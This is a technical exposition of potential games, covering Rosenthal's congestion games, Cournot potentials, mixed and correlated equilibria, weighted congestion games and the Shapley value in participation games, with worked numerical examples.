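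Rosenthal made this point in 1973 with a two-by-two game in costs. A player with cost $c_i$ has payoff $u_i=-c_i$. So if a function $C$ changes by exactly the deviator's change in cost, then $P=-C$ is an exact potential, and the equilibria are the profiles where no player can lower $C$ by deviating alone.

*Discrete Concavity for Potential Games* (Ui, 2006) gives a small game that shows the gap. Two players each choose 0 or 1, and both always incur the same cost, multiplied by six here to remove the fractions.

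| Cost to each player | 0 | 1 | | Potential $P$ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 3 | | **0** | 0 | −3 |
| **1** | 4 | 1 | | **1** | −4 | −1 |

At $(1,1)$ each player's cost is 1. The row player's cost rises to 3 if only that player switches to 0, and the column player's cost rises to 4 if only that player switches. So $(1,1)$ is an equilibrium with $P=-1$, although $P$ is higher at $(0,0)$, where it equals 0.

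Here the global maximum is also the better outcome for both players, but it doesn't have to be. Sen has a second game, in which three workers choose effort levels, the output that each of them receives is the lowest of the three levels, and each unit of effort costs the worker $c$. Its potential is

$$P(s)=\min\{s_1,s_2,s_3\}-c(s_1+s_2+s_3).$$

Suppose the first two workers choose 0 or 1, the third can also choose 2, and $c$ lies between 0 and 1. The pure equilibria are $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. If the workers switch from 0 to 1 one at a time, the first two to switch each lose $c$ and the last gains $1-c$. Setting $P(0,0,0)=0$ therefore gives $P(1,1,1)=1-3c$, which includes all three workers' costs but the output only once. If $c=1/2$, the potential is $-1/2$ when everyone works and 0 when nobody does, even though each worker earns 1/2 in the first case and nothing in the second. Some theories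 of equilibrium selection favour the global maximum of $P$, which is $(0,0,0)$ when $c=1/2$.

Ui also gives a condition under which every pure equilibrium maximises $P$. The strategies are consecutive whole numbers, and one step changes one player's number by one. The condition applies to any two profiles that are two steps apart. If their values of $P$ differ, some profile between them must have a value above the lower one. If their values are equal, some profile between them must have a value at least as high. Ui calls this the larger midpoint property and proves that under it a profile maximises $P$ if and only if it is a pure equilibrium.

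The proof follows a path of single steps from an equilibrium to any other profile, each time choosing the available intermediate profile with the highest $P$. The first step cannot raise $P$, because the starting profile is an equilibrium. If $P$ stayed level or fell and then rose, the profile just before the rise would have a lower $P$ than the property allows. So $P$ never rises along the path, and the other profile cannot have a higher $P$ than the equilibrium.

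The cost game fails this condition because the profiles between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have the values −3 and −4, both below −1. The three-firm game satisfies it, which is consistent with its single equilibrium.

### Mixed strategies

When players randomise independently, the expected value of $P$ is a potential for the game in mixed strategies (Monderer and Shapley, Lemma 2.10). This follows from the split $u_i=P+W_i$, because player $i$'s own mixed strategy does not affect the expected value of $W_i$. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) extends the lemma to games in which the players' choices must satisfy shared constraints.

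The expected value of $P$ is an average of its values at pure profiles, so it can never exceed the highest of them. Randomising therefore gives no higher maximum. There can still be mixed equilibria, and the battle of the sexes has one. Its potential is 2 when both players go to the opera, 2 when both go to the football, 0 when each goes to their own favourite, and −1 when each goes to the other's. If the row player picks the opera with probability $p$ and the column player picks it with probability $q$, the expected potential is

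$$\Phi(p,q)=5pq-2p-3q+2=\tfrac45+5\left(p-\tfrac35\right)\left(q-\tfrac25\right).$$

At the mixed equilibrium, $p=3/5$ and $q=2/5$, neither player can change $\Phi$ alone because the other player's bracket stays at zero. If both players slightly raise their probability of choosing the opera, the brackets have the same sign and $\Phi$ rises. If one raises it and the other lowers it, $\Phi$ falls. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of $\Phi$, with an expected potential of 0.8, compared with 2 at each pure equilibrium.

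*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves this for mixed equilibria of potential games in general, provided that the second derivatives of the expected potential are not all zero on the strategies in use. The expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so it can curve only when two or more players change their probabilities together. If it does curve, it must curve upward in some directions and downward in others.

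### Quantities that vary continuously

When strategies are numbers on an interval, the players can move in very small steps, and the sum of gains becomes an integral. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, gives the formula. For any smooth path $x(t)$ from the reference profile at $t=0$ to $s$ at $t=1$,

$$P(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_0^1\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial s_i}(x(t))\,x_i'(t)\,dt.$$

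Each player's marginal payoff is integrated only over that player's own movement, just as each step of a walk adds only the deviator's gain. The idea also applies to congestion games with infinitely many players, where *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) proves that the difference in potential between two profiles is the line integral along the straight segment joining them.

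The standard example is a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is $12-q_1-q_2$. Firm 1 earns $q_1(12-q_1-q_2)$, so its marginal profit is $12-2q_1-q_2$. Start at $(0,0)$, let firm 1 expand to $q_1$ and then let firm 2 expand to $q_2$:

$$P(q_1,q_2)=\int_0^{q_1}(12-2x)\,dx+\int_0^{q_2}(12-2y-q_1)\,dy=12(q_1+q_2)-q_1^2-q_2^2-q_1q_2.$$

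Integrating along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(q_1,q_2)$ gives the same function. As a check, $P$ minus firm 1's profit is $12q_2-q_2^2$, which does not depend on $q_1$.

Setting both derivatives of $P$ to zero gives $12-2q_1-q_2=0$ and $12-2q_2-q_1=0$, so $P$ peaks at $q_1=q_2=4$, where it equals 48. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16, for a joint profit of 32. If they produced 3 units each, the price would be 6 and the joint profit 36, the most that this market can yield. At that point $P$ is only 45, so $P$ is not joint profit. The exact relation is

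$$P=\text{joint profit}+q_1q_2.$$

When firm 1 increases its output, it lowers the price that firm 2 receives. Joint profit includes firm 2's loss, which firm 1 ignores, and the extra term $q_1q_2$ cancels that loss.

Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, derived the conditions under which firms that compete in this way behave as if a single agent were maximising a "fictitious" objective function. Slade also found that equilibria that do not maximise this function are generically unstable, so a market is unlikely to stay at a saddle point or minor peak, even though it satisfies the first-order conditions.

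For any number of firms, with price $a-bQ$ at total output $Q$ and a cost $c_i(q_i)$ for firm $i$, Yildiz gives the potential

$$P(q)=a\sum_i q_i-b\sum_i q_i^2-b\sum_{i<j}q_iq_j-\sum_i c_i(q_i).$$

The cross-derivative of each firm's profit is $-b$. Monderer and Shapley mistakenly print it as $a$, but this doesn't affect their argument, because the test only requires the two firms' cross-derivatives to be equal.

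The game has an exact potential only if demand is linear. With a general price function $\Pi(Q)$, firm $i$'s cross-derivative is $\Pi'(Q)+q_i\Pi''(Q)$. For two firms with different outputs, these cross-derivatives are equal only if $\Pi''(Q)=0$. With curved demand, the game can still have an ordinal potential when all firms have the same constant unit cost. Similarly, Yildiz finds that when firms set prices for differentiated products, their game has an exact potential if and only if the demand functions are linear and symmetric.

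### When there are infinitely many strategies

Corollary 2.2 relies on $P$ having a maximum, which may not exist when there are infinitely many strategies. For example, if a single player picks a whole number and receives that number as the payoff, then $P$ equals the payoff and has no maximum, because the player can always pick a larger number.

Monderer and Shapley prove that a game with an exact potential $P$ and bounded payoffs has an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon>0$, meaning a profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. We can get from any profile to any other by switching the strategies of at most $n$ players one at a time, and each switch changes $P$ by a bounded amount, so $P$ is bounded. Any profile where $P$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its least upper bound is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, because a player who gained more than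 $\varepsilon$ by deviating would raise $P$ by the same amount, above that bound.

This last step needs only the upper bound, so it also covers a one-player game from *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996). The player picks a positive number $x$ and receives $-1/x$. No choice is best, but every $x$ above $1/\varepsilon$ gives a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum, 0.

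If the potential has no upper bound, even approximate equilibria may not exist. Voorneveld repeats an example by Henk Norde and Stef Tijs in which two players choose whole numbers $i$ and $j$ and receive $i-j$ and $j-i$. The exact potential is $i+j$, and either player can always gain as much as they like by choosing a larger number. A weaker kind of stability requires only that each player either is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available payoff or receives at least some satisfactory amount $k$. No profile in this game meets that condition for any positive $k$, because the two payoffs sum to zero and cannot both be positive. Voorneveld proves that a profile with this weaker stability always exists if at most one player has infinitely many strategies.

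A true equilibrium exists if the strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded, in the case of intervals) and the payoffs are continuous. $P(s)$ is constructed as a finite sum of payoffs, so $P$ is also continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum.

This argument really does depend on the potential being exact. Voorneveld constructs a game on $[0,1]\times[0,1]$ with continuous payoffs that has an ordinal potential, which matches only the direction of each gain. One such potential is

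$$\frac{xy}{(x^2+y^2)^3},\quad\text{with the value 0 at }(0,0).$$

When $x=y$, this potential equals $1/(8x^4)$, which grows without limit near the origin. Voorneveld proves that no other ordinal potential for this game has a maximum either. The game has an equilibrium at $(0,0)$, because a player who deviates alone still earns zero, but maximising a potential will not find it.

### Concave potentials

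In the Cournot market, the only equilibrium was the peak of $P$. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, proves a stronger result for games with bounded payoffs, convex strategy sets and a smooth concave potential, which has no separate lower peaks. In these games, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of profiles that maximise $P$.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy profile from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own strategy, and no player gains by playing a different one. Pure and mixed Nash equilibria are special cases in which the recommendations are independent, so the theorem covers them too.

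The main idea is a comparison with a maximiser $t$ of $P$. Suppose player $i$ always moves a tiny fraction of the way from the recommended $s_i$ towards $t_i$. In a correlated equilibrium this cannot pay on average, so the average of $\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_i}(s)\,(t_i-s_i)$ is at most zero. Adding over the players, the average of $\nabla P(s)\cdot(t-s)$ is at most zero. A concave function lies below its tangents, which gives

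$$P(t)-P(s)\le\nabla P(s)\cdot(t-s).$$

So the average of $P(t)-P(s)$ is also at most zero. But $P(t)$ is the maximum, so this difference is never negative, and it must be zero for almost every profile the mediator draws.

Yildiz notes that the converse also holds. Any distribution over the maximisers is a correlated equilibrium, because no player gains by leaving a maximiser, whatever the others are recommended to play. If the strategy sets are compact and $P$ is strictly concave, there is only one correlated equilibrium.

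The Cournot potential is strictly concave. If each firm can produce up to 6 units, the most either would ever want to produce, then producing 4 each is the only correlated equilibrium. A mediator who sends private recommendations therefore cannot raise the firms' joint profit above 32, even though 36 is possible. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) finds that a mediator can improve on Nash equilibrium in a class of symmetric two-player games, including Cournot duopoly, if the players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear the recommendation. Each firm then weighs only the average result of following, which loosens the constraint on the mediator.

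Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, apply the theorem to groups that average their members' reports. Each player wants the average to land close to a private target and loses the squared distance. With two players, reports $x_1,x_2$, targets $t_1,t_2$ and average $\hat x$, the potential for these losses is

$$\phi(x_1,x_2)=\hat x^2-t_1x_1-t_2x_2.$$

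The potential $\phi$ is convex and the players minimise losses, so every pure equilibrium is a minimum of $\phi$, just as it would be a maximum of a concave potential if they maximised payoffs. Suppose two reviewers score a paper from 0 to 10, and the first wants the average to be 6 while the second wants it to be 8. If both report their targets, the average is 7 and $\phi=-51$. At the minimum, the first reports 2 and the second reports 10, so the average is 6 and $\phi=-56$. The second reviewer wants a higher average but is already giving the highest possible score.

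Li and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. If all the targets differ, at most one player reports a non-extreme value, and if there is such a player, the average equals that player's target.

Concavity does not ensure that every equilibrium maximises the potential unless the potential is also smooth. Suppose Sen's three workers can choose any effort from 0 to 1, with $c=1/2$. The potential is still concave, but it has a kink wherever the efforts are equal. Every common effort level $e$ is an equilibrium, because a worker who does more produces nothing extra and one who does less loses more output than they save in effort. At these equilibria $P=-e/2$, so only $e=0$ maximises it. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) finds the same in its own class of games, where the equilibria coincide with the maximisers if the collective part of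 the payoffs is differentiable and may not if it isn't.

Cutting a smooth game down to a few strategies can also break the result. Ui's cost game comes from one in which both players choose numbers in $[0,1]$ and receive

$$-x_1^2-x_2^2+x_1x_2+\tfrac13x_1+\tfrac12x_2.$$

This function is strictly concave, and the only equilibrium is at $(7/18,\,4/9)$. When the players may choose only 0 or 1, the first-order conditions no longer apply, and the second equilibrium at $(1,1)$ appears. If the potential has the larger midpoint property, every pure equilibrium again maximises it, but Ui left open whether Neyman's stronger conclusion about correlated equilibria has a discrete counterpart.

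## Congestion games and other structures that guarantee a potential

If twenty drivers each choose between two roads, the game has 1,048,576 profiles, and a test of the payoff table has to go through all of them. But the game can be described by just two lists, which give the travel time on each road for 1 to 20 users. Some kinds of rules guarantee an exact potential, and anyone who recognises them can write the potential down without making the table. The best-known example is the congestion game, which Rosenthal studied in 1973.

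### Rosenthal's model and his function

A congestion game has a finite set of resources. Each strategy is a set of resources, and different players may have different sets to choose from. When $k$ players use resource $e$, each incurs a cost $c_e(k)$, and a player's total cost is the sum of these costs over the resources they choose. Meyers and Schulz (2008), in *The Complexity of Welfare Maximization in Congestion Games*, describe the two applications Rosenthal had in mind. In one, drivers choose routes through a road network. In the other, firms choose between production processes that need different inputs.

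Let $x_e(s)$ be the number of players who use resource $e$ at profile $s$. Rosenthal's function is

$$C(s)=\sum_e\sum_{k=1}^{x_e(s)}c_e(k).$$

For each resource, the function $C$ adds the cost with one user, the cost with two, and so on up to the current number of users. Players want low costs, so the exact potential is $P=-C$.

To prove this, suppose one player switches from a set of resources $S$ to another set $T$.

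- Resources in both sets, or in neither, keep the same number of users. Their part of $C$ stays the same, and so does what the player pays for them.
- A resource in $S$ but not in $T$ goes from $x_e$ users to $x_e-1$. Its sum loses the last term, $c_e(x_e)$, which is what the player was paying for it.
- A resource in $T$ but not in $S$ goes from $x_e$ users to $x_e+1$. Its sum gains the term $c_e(x_e+1)$, which is what the player now pays for it.

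The change in $C$ is therefore the player's change in cost.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the cost functions, which can rise with use, as on a crowded road, or fall, as when users split a fixed bill. If a bill of 12 is split equally, the cost per user is 12, 6 or 4 for one, two or three users, so the resource adds 12 + 6 + 4 = 22 to $C$ when three players use it. The game also still has a potential if players have fixed personal costs. For example, if only one driver has to pay a toll on road B, we can model the toll as an extra resource that this driver uses whenever they take road B and that nobody else uses.

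A congestion game has a potential because all users of a resource receive the same payoff from it, and that payoff depends only on the number of users.

### Three drivers and two roads

Suppose three drivers each choose road A, which costs $2x$ each when $x$ drivers use it, or road B, which costs $x+3$ each.

| Drivers on A | Cost each on A | Cost each on B | Rosenthal's function | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
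| 0 | – | 6 | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | – | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 18 |

The function is lowest when two drivers take A and one takes B. Each driver's cost is then 4. Switching roads would raise it to 5 for a driver on A and to 6 for the driver on B, so this is an equilibrium. Any of the three drivers can be the one on B, so there are three such equilibria.

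The same method finds the potential function for any number of drivers, because the function depends only on how many use each road. With 100 drivers there are about $10^{30}$ profiles but only 101 possible numbers of drivers on A. At equilibrium, 34 drivers use A at a cost of 68 each, and 66 use B at a cost of 69 each. Switching to the other road would raise any driver's cost to 70.

Rosenthal's function differs from the total cost. With two drivers on A, the function is 10 and the total cost is 12, because the total counts 4 for each driver on A, while the function counts 2 for one and 4 for the other. The total is also 12 with only one driver on A, but that is not an equilibrium. If one of the two drivers on B moves to A, the mover's cost falls by 1, the cost to the driver already on A rises by 2, and the cost to the driver left on B falls by 1. The total stays the same, but the function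 falls by 1, as the mover's cost does.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, an equilibrium can also be worse in total than another outcome. If road B has a cost of 7 however many drivers use it, all three drivers take A at a cost of 6 each, or 18 in total. If one of them took B instead, the total would fall to 15, but that driver's cost would rise to 7.

Meyers and Schulz show that minimising the total cost is usually harder than finding an equilibrium, and is NP-hard for most versions of the game. When all drivers have the same start and destination and costs never fall with use, an efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium, but minimising the total cost is still NP-hard. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) classifies how hard it is to find the lowest value of Rosenthal's function, based on how many resources a player can use at once.

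### Every finite potential game is a congestion game

Monderer and Shapley's Theorem 3.2, the converse of Rosenthal's result, states that every finite game with an exact potential is a congestion game, once each strategy is relabelled as a suitable set of resources. *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered* (Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues, 1999) gives an easier proof.

*Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* splits $u_i=P+W_i$, as in the first section, into a coordination game $P$ and a dummy game $W_i$. Each part gets its own set of resources. For simplicity, resources here add to their users' payoffs instead of subtracting from them.

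**Resources that give payoff $P$.** There is one resource for each profile $t$. Player $i$ uses it when playing $t_i$, $i$'s strategy in $t$. It gives each user a payoff of $P(t)$ if all $n$ players use it, and nothing otherwise. At profile $s$, the only one of these resources that everybody uses is the one for $s$, so every player receives $P(s)$ from them.

**Resources that give $W_i$.** Each player $i$ has one resource for every combination $t_{-i}$ of the others' strategies. Player $i$ always uses it, and any other player $j$ uses it unless $j$ plays $t_j$. A player who is alone on the resource receives $W_i(t_{-i})$ from it; otherwise its users receive nothing. At profile $s$, player $i$ is alone only on the resource for $s_{-i}$, because for any other combination at least one player is not playing the strategy listed and so uses the resource too. Player $i$ therefore receives $W_i(s_{-i})$,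 and nobody else receives anything from $i$'s resources.

In the prisoner's dilemma, $P$ is 4 if both suspects confess, 3 if only one does and 0 if neither does. $W_i$ is −3 if the other suspect confesses and 6 if the other stays silent. The game needs eight resources. The table shows the case where the row player confesses and the column player stays silent.

| Resource | Pays | Row uses it | Column uses it | Result |
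|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both confess | 4 if shared | yes | no | nothing |
| Only row confesses | 3 if shared | yes | yes | 3 to each |
| Only column confesses | 3 if shared | no | no | nothing |
| Both silent | 0 if shared | no | yes | nothing |
| Row's, for column confessing | −3 if alone | yes | yes | nothing |
| Row's, for column silent | 6 if alone | yes | no | 6 to row |
| Column's, for row confessing | −3 if alone | no | yes | −3 to column |
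| Column's, for row silent | 6 if alone | yes | yes | nothing |

The row player gets $3+6=9$ and the column player gets $3-3=0$, as in the original table.

A game with $K$ profiles in which player $i$ has $k_i$ strategies needs $K+\sum_iK/k_i$ resources. For two players with $N$ strategies each, that is $N^2+2N$. For ten players with three strategies each, it is 255,879, more than four times the number of profiles. So the theorem doesn't help anyone recognise a potential game or describe it briefly. It also uses $P$ to set the payments, so $P$ has to be known first. *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020) studies two players who each know only their own payoffs. Neither can work out $P$ alone, so the paper considers only games with enough structure for each player to know the costs of the resources they might use.

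This construction can always be set up so that no resource's cost falls when more players use it. We subtract a large enough constant from $P$ and add it to every $W_i$, so that $P$ is never positive and $W_i$ is never negative. *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2013) goes further and turns the resources into roads in a single network, where all players share one start and one destination. Private roads with zero cost link these roads so that each player's routes match that player's strategies.

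### Costs that differ by player

Rosenthal's function adds up terms such as "the cost for the second user", which must be the same whoever that user is. If a crowded road bothers one driver more than another, that cost has no single value.

Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, studied the case where each player picks a single resource and has their own payoff function for each one, which never rises with the number of users. His example of what can go wrong has two players and three roads. Player 1 gets 3 from road 1 if alone there and 0 if sharing it, and always gets 2 from road 2 and 1 from road 3. For player 2, roads 1 and 2 swap roles. (Milchtaich gives only the order of the payoffs; these numbers fit it.)

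| Player 1 on | Player 2 on | Next move | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| road 3 | road 2 | player 1 goes to road 2 | 1 → 2 |
| road 2 | road 2 | player 2 goes to road 3 | 0 → 1 |
| road 2 | road 3 | player 1 goes to road 1 | 2 → 3 |
| road 1 | road 3 | player 2 goes to road 1 | 1 → 2 |
| road 1 | road 1 | player 1 goes to road 3 | 0 → 1 |
| road 3 | road 1 | player 2 goes to road 2 | 2 → 3 |

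The last move returns both players to their starting strategies. The loop sum is 6, so the game has no exact potential. Every move in the loop benefits the player who makes it, so the game also has no function that increases whenever a player gains by moving.

The game still has two pure equilibria. In one, each player is alone on their own favourite road, and in the other, each is alone on the other player's favourite. Milchtaich proves that games of this kind always have a pure equilibrium by adding the players one at a time. Suppose the first $n-1$ players are in equilibrium and a new player takes their best resource. That resource now has one extra user, and the others are unchanged. If one of its users now wants to leave, they move to their best alternative, which then has the extra user, and so on. Nobody who has moved wants to move again, because they chose their resource with the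 extra user already counted, and no other resource can become less crowded than it was then. The chain therefore stops after at most $n$ moves. Starting from an empty game, it takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ moves to reach an equilibrium with all $n$ players.

Milchtaich applies the theorem to animals choosing where to feed. In a 1979 experiment, Milinsky fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank, and on average the fish split between the ends in proportion to the food supplied at each. The theorem implies that a stable division exists for any number of fish and feeding places, even if the fish like different foods, as long as fish at the same place eat at equal rates.

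### Players of different weight

The other common change is to give each player $i$ a weight $d_i$, so that a lorry might count as two cars, and to let the cost of a resource depend on the total weight on it.

Suppose a car of weight 1 and a lorry of weight 2 can each use a road or stay at home for free. The road costs $c(x)$ per unit of weight when the total weight is $x$, so the lorry pays twice what the car pays. The car joins, the lorry joins, the car leaves and the lorry leaves. Their changes in cost add up to

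$$c(1)+2c(3)-c(3)-2c(2)=c(1)-2c(2)+c(3).$$

The sum $c(1)-2c(2)+c(3)$ is zero only if the cost rises by as much from 1 to 2 as from 2 to 3. If $c(x)=x$, the sum is $1-4+3=0$, and if $c(x)=x^2$, it is $1-8+9=2$.

Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011), in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games*, prove that a set of cost functions guarantees an exact potential for any players, weights and strategies if and only if every function in it has the form $ax+b$. They start from the four-cycle test and vary the weights, which turns the test's condition into a differential equation that only these functions solve.

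The rule assumes that each player's cost is proportional to their weight. If the car and the lorry each have cost $c(x)$ instead, the loop sum is $c(1)-c(2)$, so there is no exact potential even when $c(x)=x$. That version still has a weighted potential, because dividing a player's costs by their weight only rescales them. A weighted potential also exists for exponential costs $ae^{\phi x}+b$, provided that $\phi$ is the same on every resource.

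With other costs, a weighted congestion game may have no pure equilibrium. Harks and colleagues cite a two-player example by Michel Goemans and colleagues in which every cost is a polynomial of degree at most two. Harks and Klimm later showed that, for smooth cost functions, only the linear and exponential families guarantee a pure equilibrium in every weighted congestion game.

Milchtaich's 1996 paper has an example that is easier to follow, although it combines weights with player-specific payoffs. Three players with weights 1, 2 and 3 each pick one of three resources. With the payoffs he chose, their best choices are as follows:

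- Player 1 takes resource 3 unless player 3 is there, and otherwise takes resource 2.
- Player 2 takes resource 2 unless player 1 is there, and otherwise takes resource 3.
- Player 3 takes resource 3 unless player 2 is there, and otherwise takes resource 1.

If player 1 is on resource 3, then player 2 is on resource 2, so player 3 is on resource 3 and player 1 wants to leave. If player 1 is on resource 2, then player 2 is on resource 3, so player 3 is on resource 1 and player 1 wants to move to resource 3. Neither case is an equilibrium. The weights matter because player 3 minds sharing with player 2 but not with the lighter player 1.

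When players can choose sets of resources, either weights or player-specific costs are enough to represent any finite game, as Milchtaich proved in 2013. For player-specific costs, create one resource for each profile, as in the disguise above, and have it give each player their own payoff at that profile when everyone uses it. Matching pennies then becomes a congestion game with four resources. For weights, Milchtaich gives each player a different weight, chosen so that any two players together weigh more than any one alone. The cost of a resource can then depend on which player is using it alone. So the label "congestion game" doesn't guarantee a potential unless the users are interchangeable.

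Restricting the strategies can guarantee a pure equilibrium without guaranteeing a potential. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) cites Takazawa's result that a weighted game has a pure equilibrium if each player's strategies form a matroid and extra users never lower a resource's cost. For example, a player's strategies could be all sets of three resources, where the player can get from any strategy to any other by exchanging one resource at a time. The result holds even if a resource's cost depends on exactly who uses it.

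With infinitely many very small players, no player's own weight affects the load. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* notes that a weighted potential then always exists if a single total measures congestion and everyone adds to it, but may not exist if there are several totals and players contribute to them in different proportions.

### Games played in pairs on a network

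In some games the players are the points of a network, and each plays a two-player game with every neighbour. A player must use the same strategy against all neighbours and receives the sum of the payoffs. Szabó and Borsos survey such games, mostly on regular grids, and analyse them with the methods physicists use for magnets, where each atom also interacts with its neighbours.

If each pair game has an exact potential, the sum of the pair potentials is an exact potential for the whole game. When a player switches strategy, only the games with their neighbours change, and the potential of each of those games changes by the player's gain in it. The sum therefore changes by the player's total gain.

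The converse is also true, so the whole game has an exact potential if and only if every pair game has one. To see why, suppose neighbours $i$ and $j$ switch strategies and then switch back, forming a loop. The payoffs $i$ gets from players other than $j$ don't depend on $j$'s strategy, so they cancel around the loop. The payoffs $j$ gets from players other than $i$ cancel in the same way, leaving only the loop sum of the game between $i$ and $j$. If even one pair plays matching pennies, the whole game has no exact potential. Every symmetric 2×2 game has an exact potential, so any network of such games has one too, even if different pairs play different games.

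For example, suppose twenty radio operators sit in a circle. Each picks one of two channels and gets a point for each neighbour on the other channel. Two neighbours always get the same payoff from their pairing, so the potential is the number of neighbouring pairs on different channels. It reaches its maximum of 20 when the channels alternate round the circle. If the channels alternate in blocks of two, each operator has one neighbour on the other channel and would still have one after switching. This is also an equilibrium, but its potential is only 10.

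Pair games also explain why costs of the form $ax+b$ guarantee a potential with weighted players. Player $i$'s cost on a resource is $d_i(ax+b)$, which is the sum of $ad_i^2+bd_i$ and a term $ad_id_j$ for each other user $j$. The term $ad_id_j$ is the same for both players in the pair, so the potential counts it once per pair. With $c(x)=x^2$, the lorry raises the car's cost by 8, from 1 to 9, but the car raises the lorry's by 10, from 8 to 18. The difference of 2 is the loop sum found above.

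### Choosing how to use a resource as well as which

In a congestion game, players choose which resources to use but not how to use them, while in a network of pair games they choose how to play but not their neighbours. In Kukushkin's (2016) *A universal construction generating potential games*, players choose both a set of resources and a way of using them, and all users of a resource receive the same payoff from it.

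Kukushkin proves that such a game has an exact potential if each resource's payoff depends only on the number of users whenever at least one player who could use it does not. When all of those players use it, the payoff may depend on their choices in any way.

Suppose three hauliers can each drive a light or a heavy truck over a bridge. A lone user gets 5 and two users get 4 each, whatever they drive. If all three use the bridge, each gets $3-h$, where $h$ is the number of heavy trucks. The potential is then $5+4+(3-h)$, which is Rosenthal's sum with the actual payoff as its last term. If one haulier leaves, the potential drops by $3-h$ to 9, and $3-h$ is also the payoff that haulier gives up. If one switches from a heavy truck to a light one, the potential and that haulier's payoff both rise by 1.

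To see why the condition is needed, suppose a haulier alone on a bridge gets $a$ with a light truck and $b$ with a heavy one. If a second haulier also uses the bridge, each gets $v$ when the first haulier's truck is light and $w$ when it is heavy. The first haulier starts alone with a light truck. The second joins and gains $v$, the first changes to a heavy truck and gains $w-v$, the second leaves and loses $w$, and the first changes back and gains $a-b$. These changes sum to $a-b$. An exact potential requires the sum to be zero, so the first haulier's payoff can't depend on its truck when it is alone. Kukushkin shows more generally that any resource that breaks the condition can be added to some congestion game so that the resulting game has no exact potential.

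The class also includes a model of social choice by Michel Le Breton and Shlomo Weber. A player's payoff is the sum of their own taste for an option, a term for each other player that is the same for both members of the pair, and a term that depends on how many people chose the same option. The potential is the sum of all the players' tastes, each pair's term counted once, and Rosenthal's sum for the terms that depend on how many people chose each option. Kukushkin thought there were probably other undescribed examples but had not been able to find one.

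### Participation games and the Shapley value

In these examples, the rules fix what each player receives. Sometimes only the group's total is fixed and must be divided among its members. Monderer and Shapley studied this problem in their participation games, where each player chooses whether to join a group. If the set of members is $S$, the group earns $v(S)$ and divides all of it among them. Players who stay out get a fixed amount, which is zero here. The question is which ways of dividing $v(S)$ give the game an exact potential.

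Suppose a singer earns 4 alone, a pianist earns 2 alone, and together they earn 12, of which the singer gets $y$. The singer joins and gains 4, the pianist joins and gains $12-y$, the singer leaves and loses $y$, and the pianist leaves and loses 2. These changes sum to $14-2y$. An exact potential requires the sum to be zero, so the singer must get 7 and the pianist 5. An equal split doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a split in proportion to what each earns alone, which would give the singer 8 and the pianist 4.

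The shares 7 and 5 are the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A player's Shapley value is the amount by which the total rises when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders in which the players could join one at a time. The singer adds 4 if first and $12-2=10$ if second, for an average of 7.

Monderer and Shapley proved that this holds for any number of players. Among the rules that divide the whole total, the Shapley value is the only one that always gives the participation game an exact potential. Most of the proof fits in a few lines. Let $Q(S)$ be the potential when the members are $S$, with $Q=0$ for the empty group. A member's share must equal the change in $Q$ when they join, $Q(S)-Q(S\setminus i)$, and the shares must add up to $v(S)$. If there are $m$ members, this gives

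$$Q(S)=\frac{1}{m}\Big[v(S)+\sum_{i\in S}Q(S\setminus i)\Big].$$

So $Q$ is fixed for groups of one, then two, and so on, and only one way of dividing the money can work. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had shown that the shares from this formula are the Shapley values.

Add a drummer who earns nothing alone.

| Members | Total earned $v$ | Potential $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | 4 | 4 |
| Pianist | 2 | 2 |
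| Drummer | 0 | 0 |
| Singer, pianist | 12 | 9 |
| Singer, drummer | 8 | 6 |
| Pianist, drummer | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 18 | 12 |

When all three play, the singer gets $12-3=9$, the pianist $12-6=6$ and the drummer $12-9=3$. Averaging over the six orders of arrival gives the same numbers.

Reshef Meir applies Hart and Mas-Colell's result to each resource of a congestion game separately. If the users of each resource split its payoff or cost according to the Shapley value, the game has an exact potential, even when the users differ. Rosenthal's model is the special case in which a resource's total payoff or cost depends only on the number of users, because the Shapley value then gives everyone an equal share.

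This also fixes the example of the road with $c(x)=x^2$. The car alone has a cost of 1, the lorry alone has a cost of 8, and together they have a cost of 27. Dividing the 27 by weight gives 9 and 18, which gave a loop sum of 2. The Shapley value assigns 10 to the car and 17 to the lorry, so the loop sum is $1+17-10-8=0$. But a driver's cost now depends on which vehicles share the road, not just on their total weight. Three cars also have a total cost of 27, but each car's share is 9 instead of 10.

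## Games without improvement cycles

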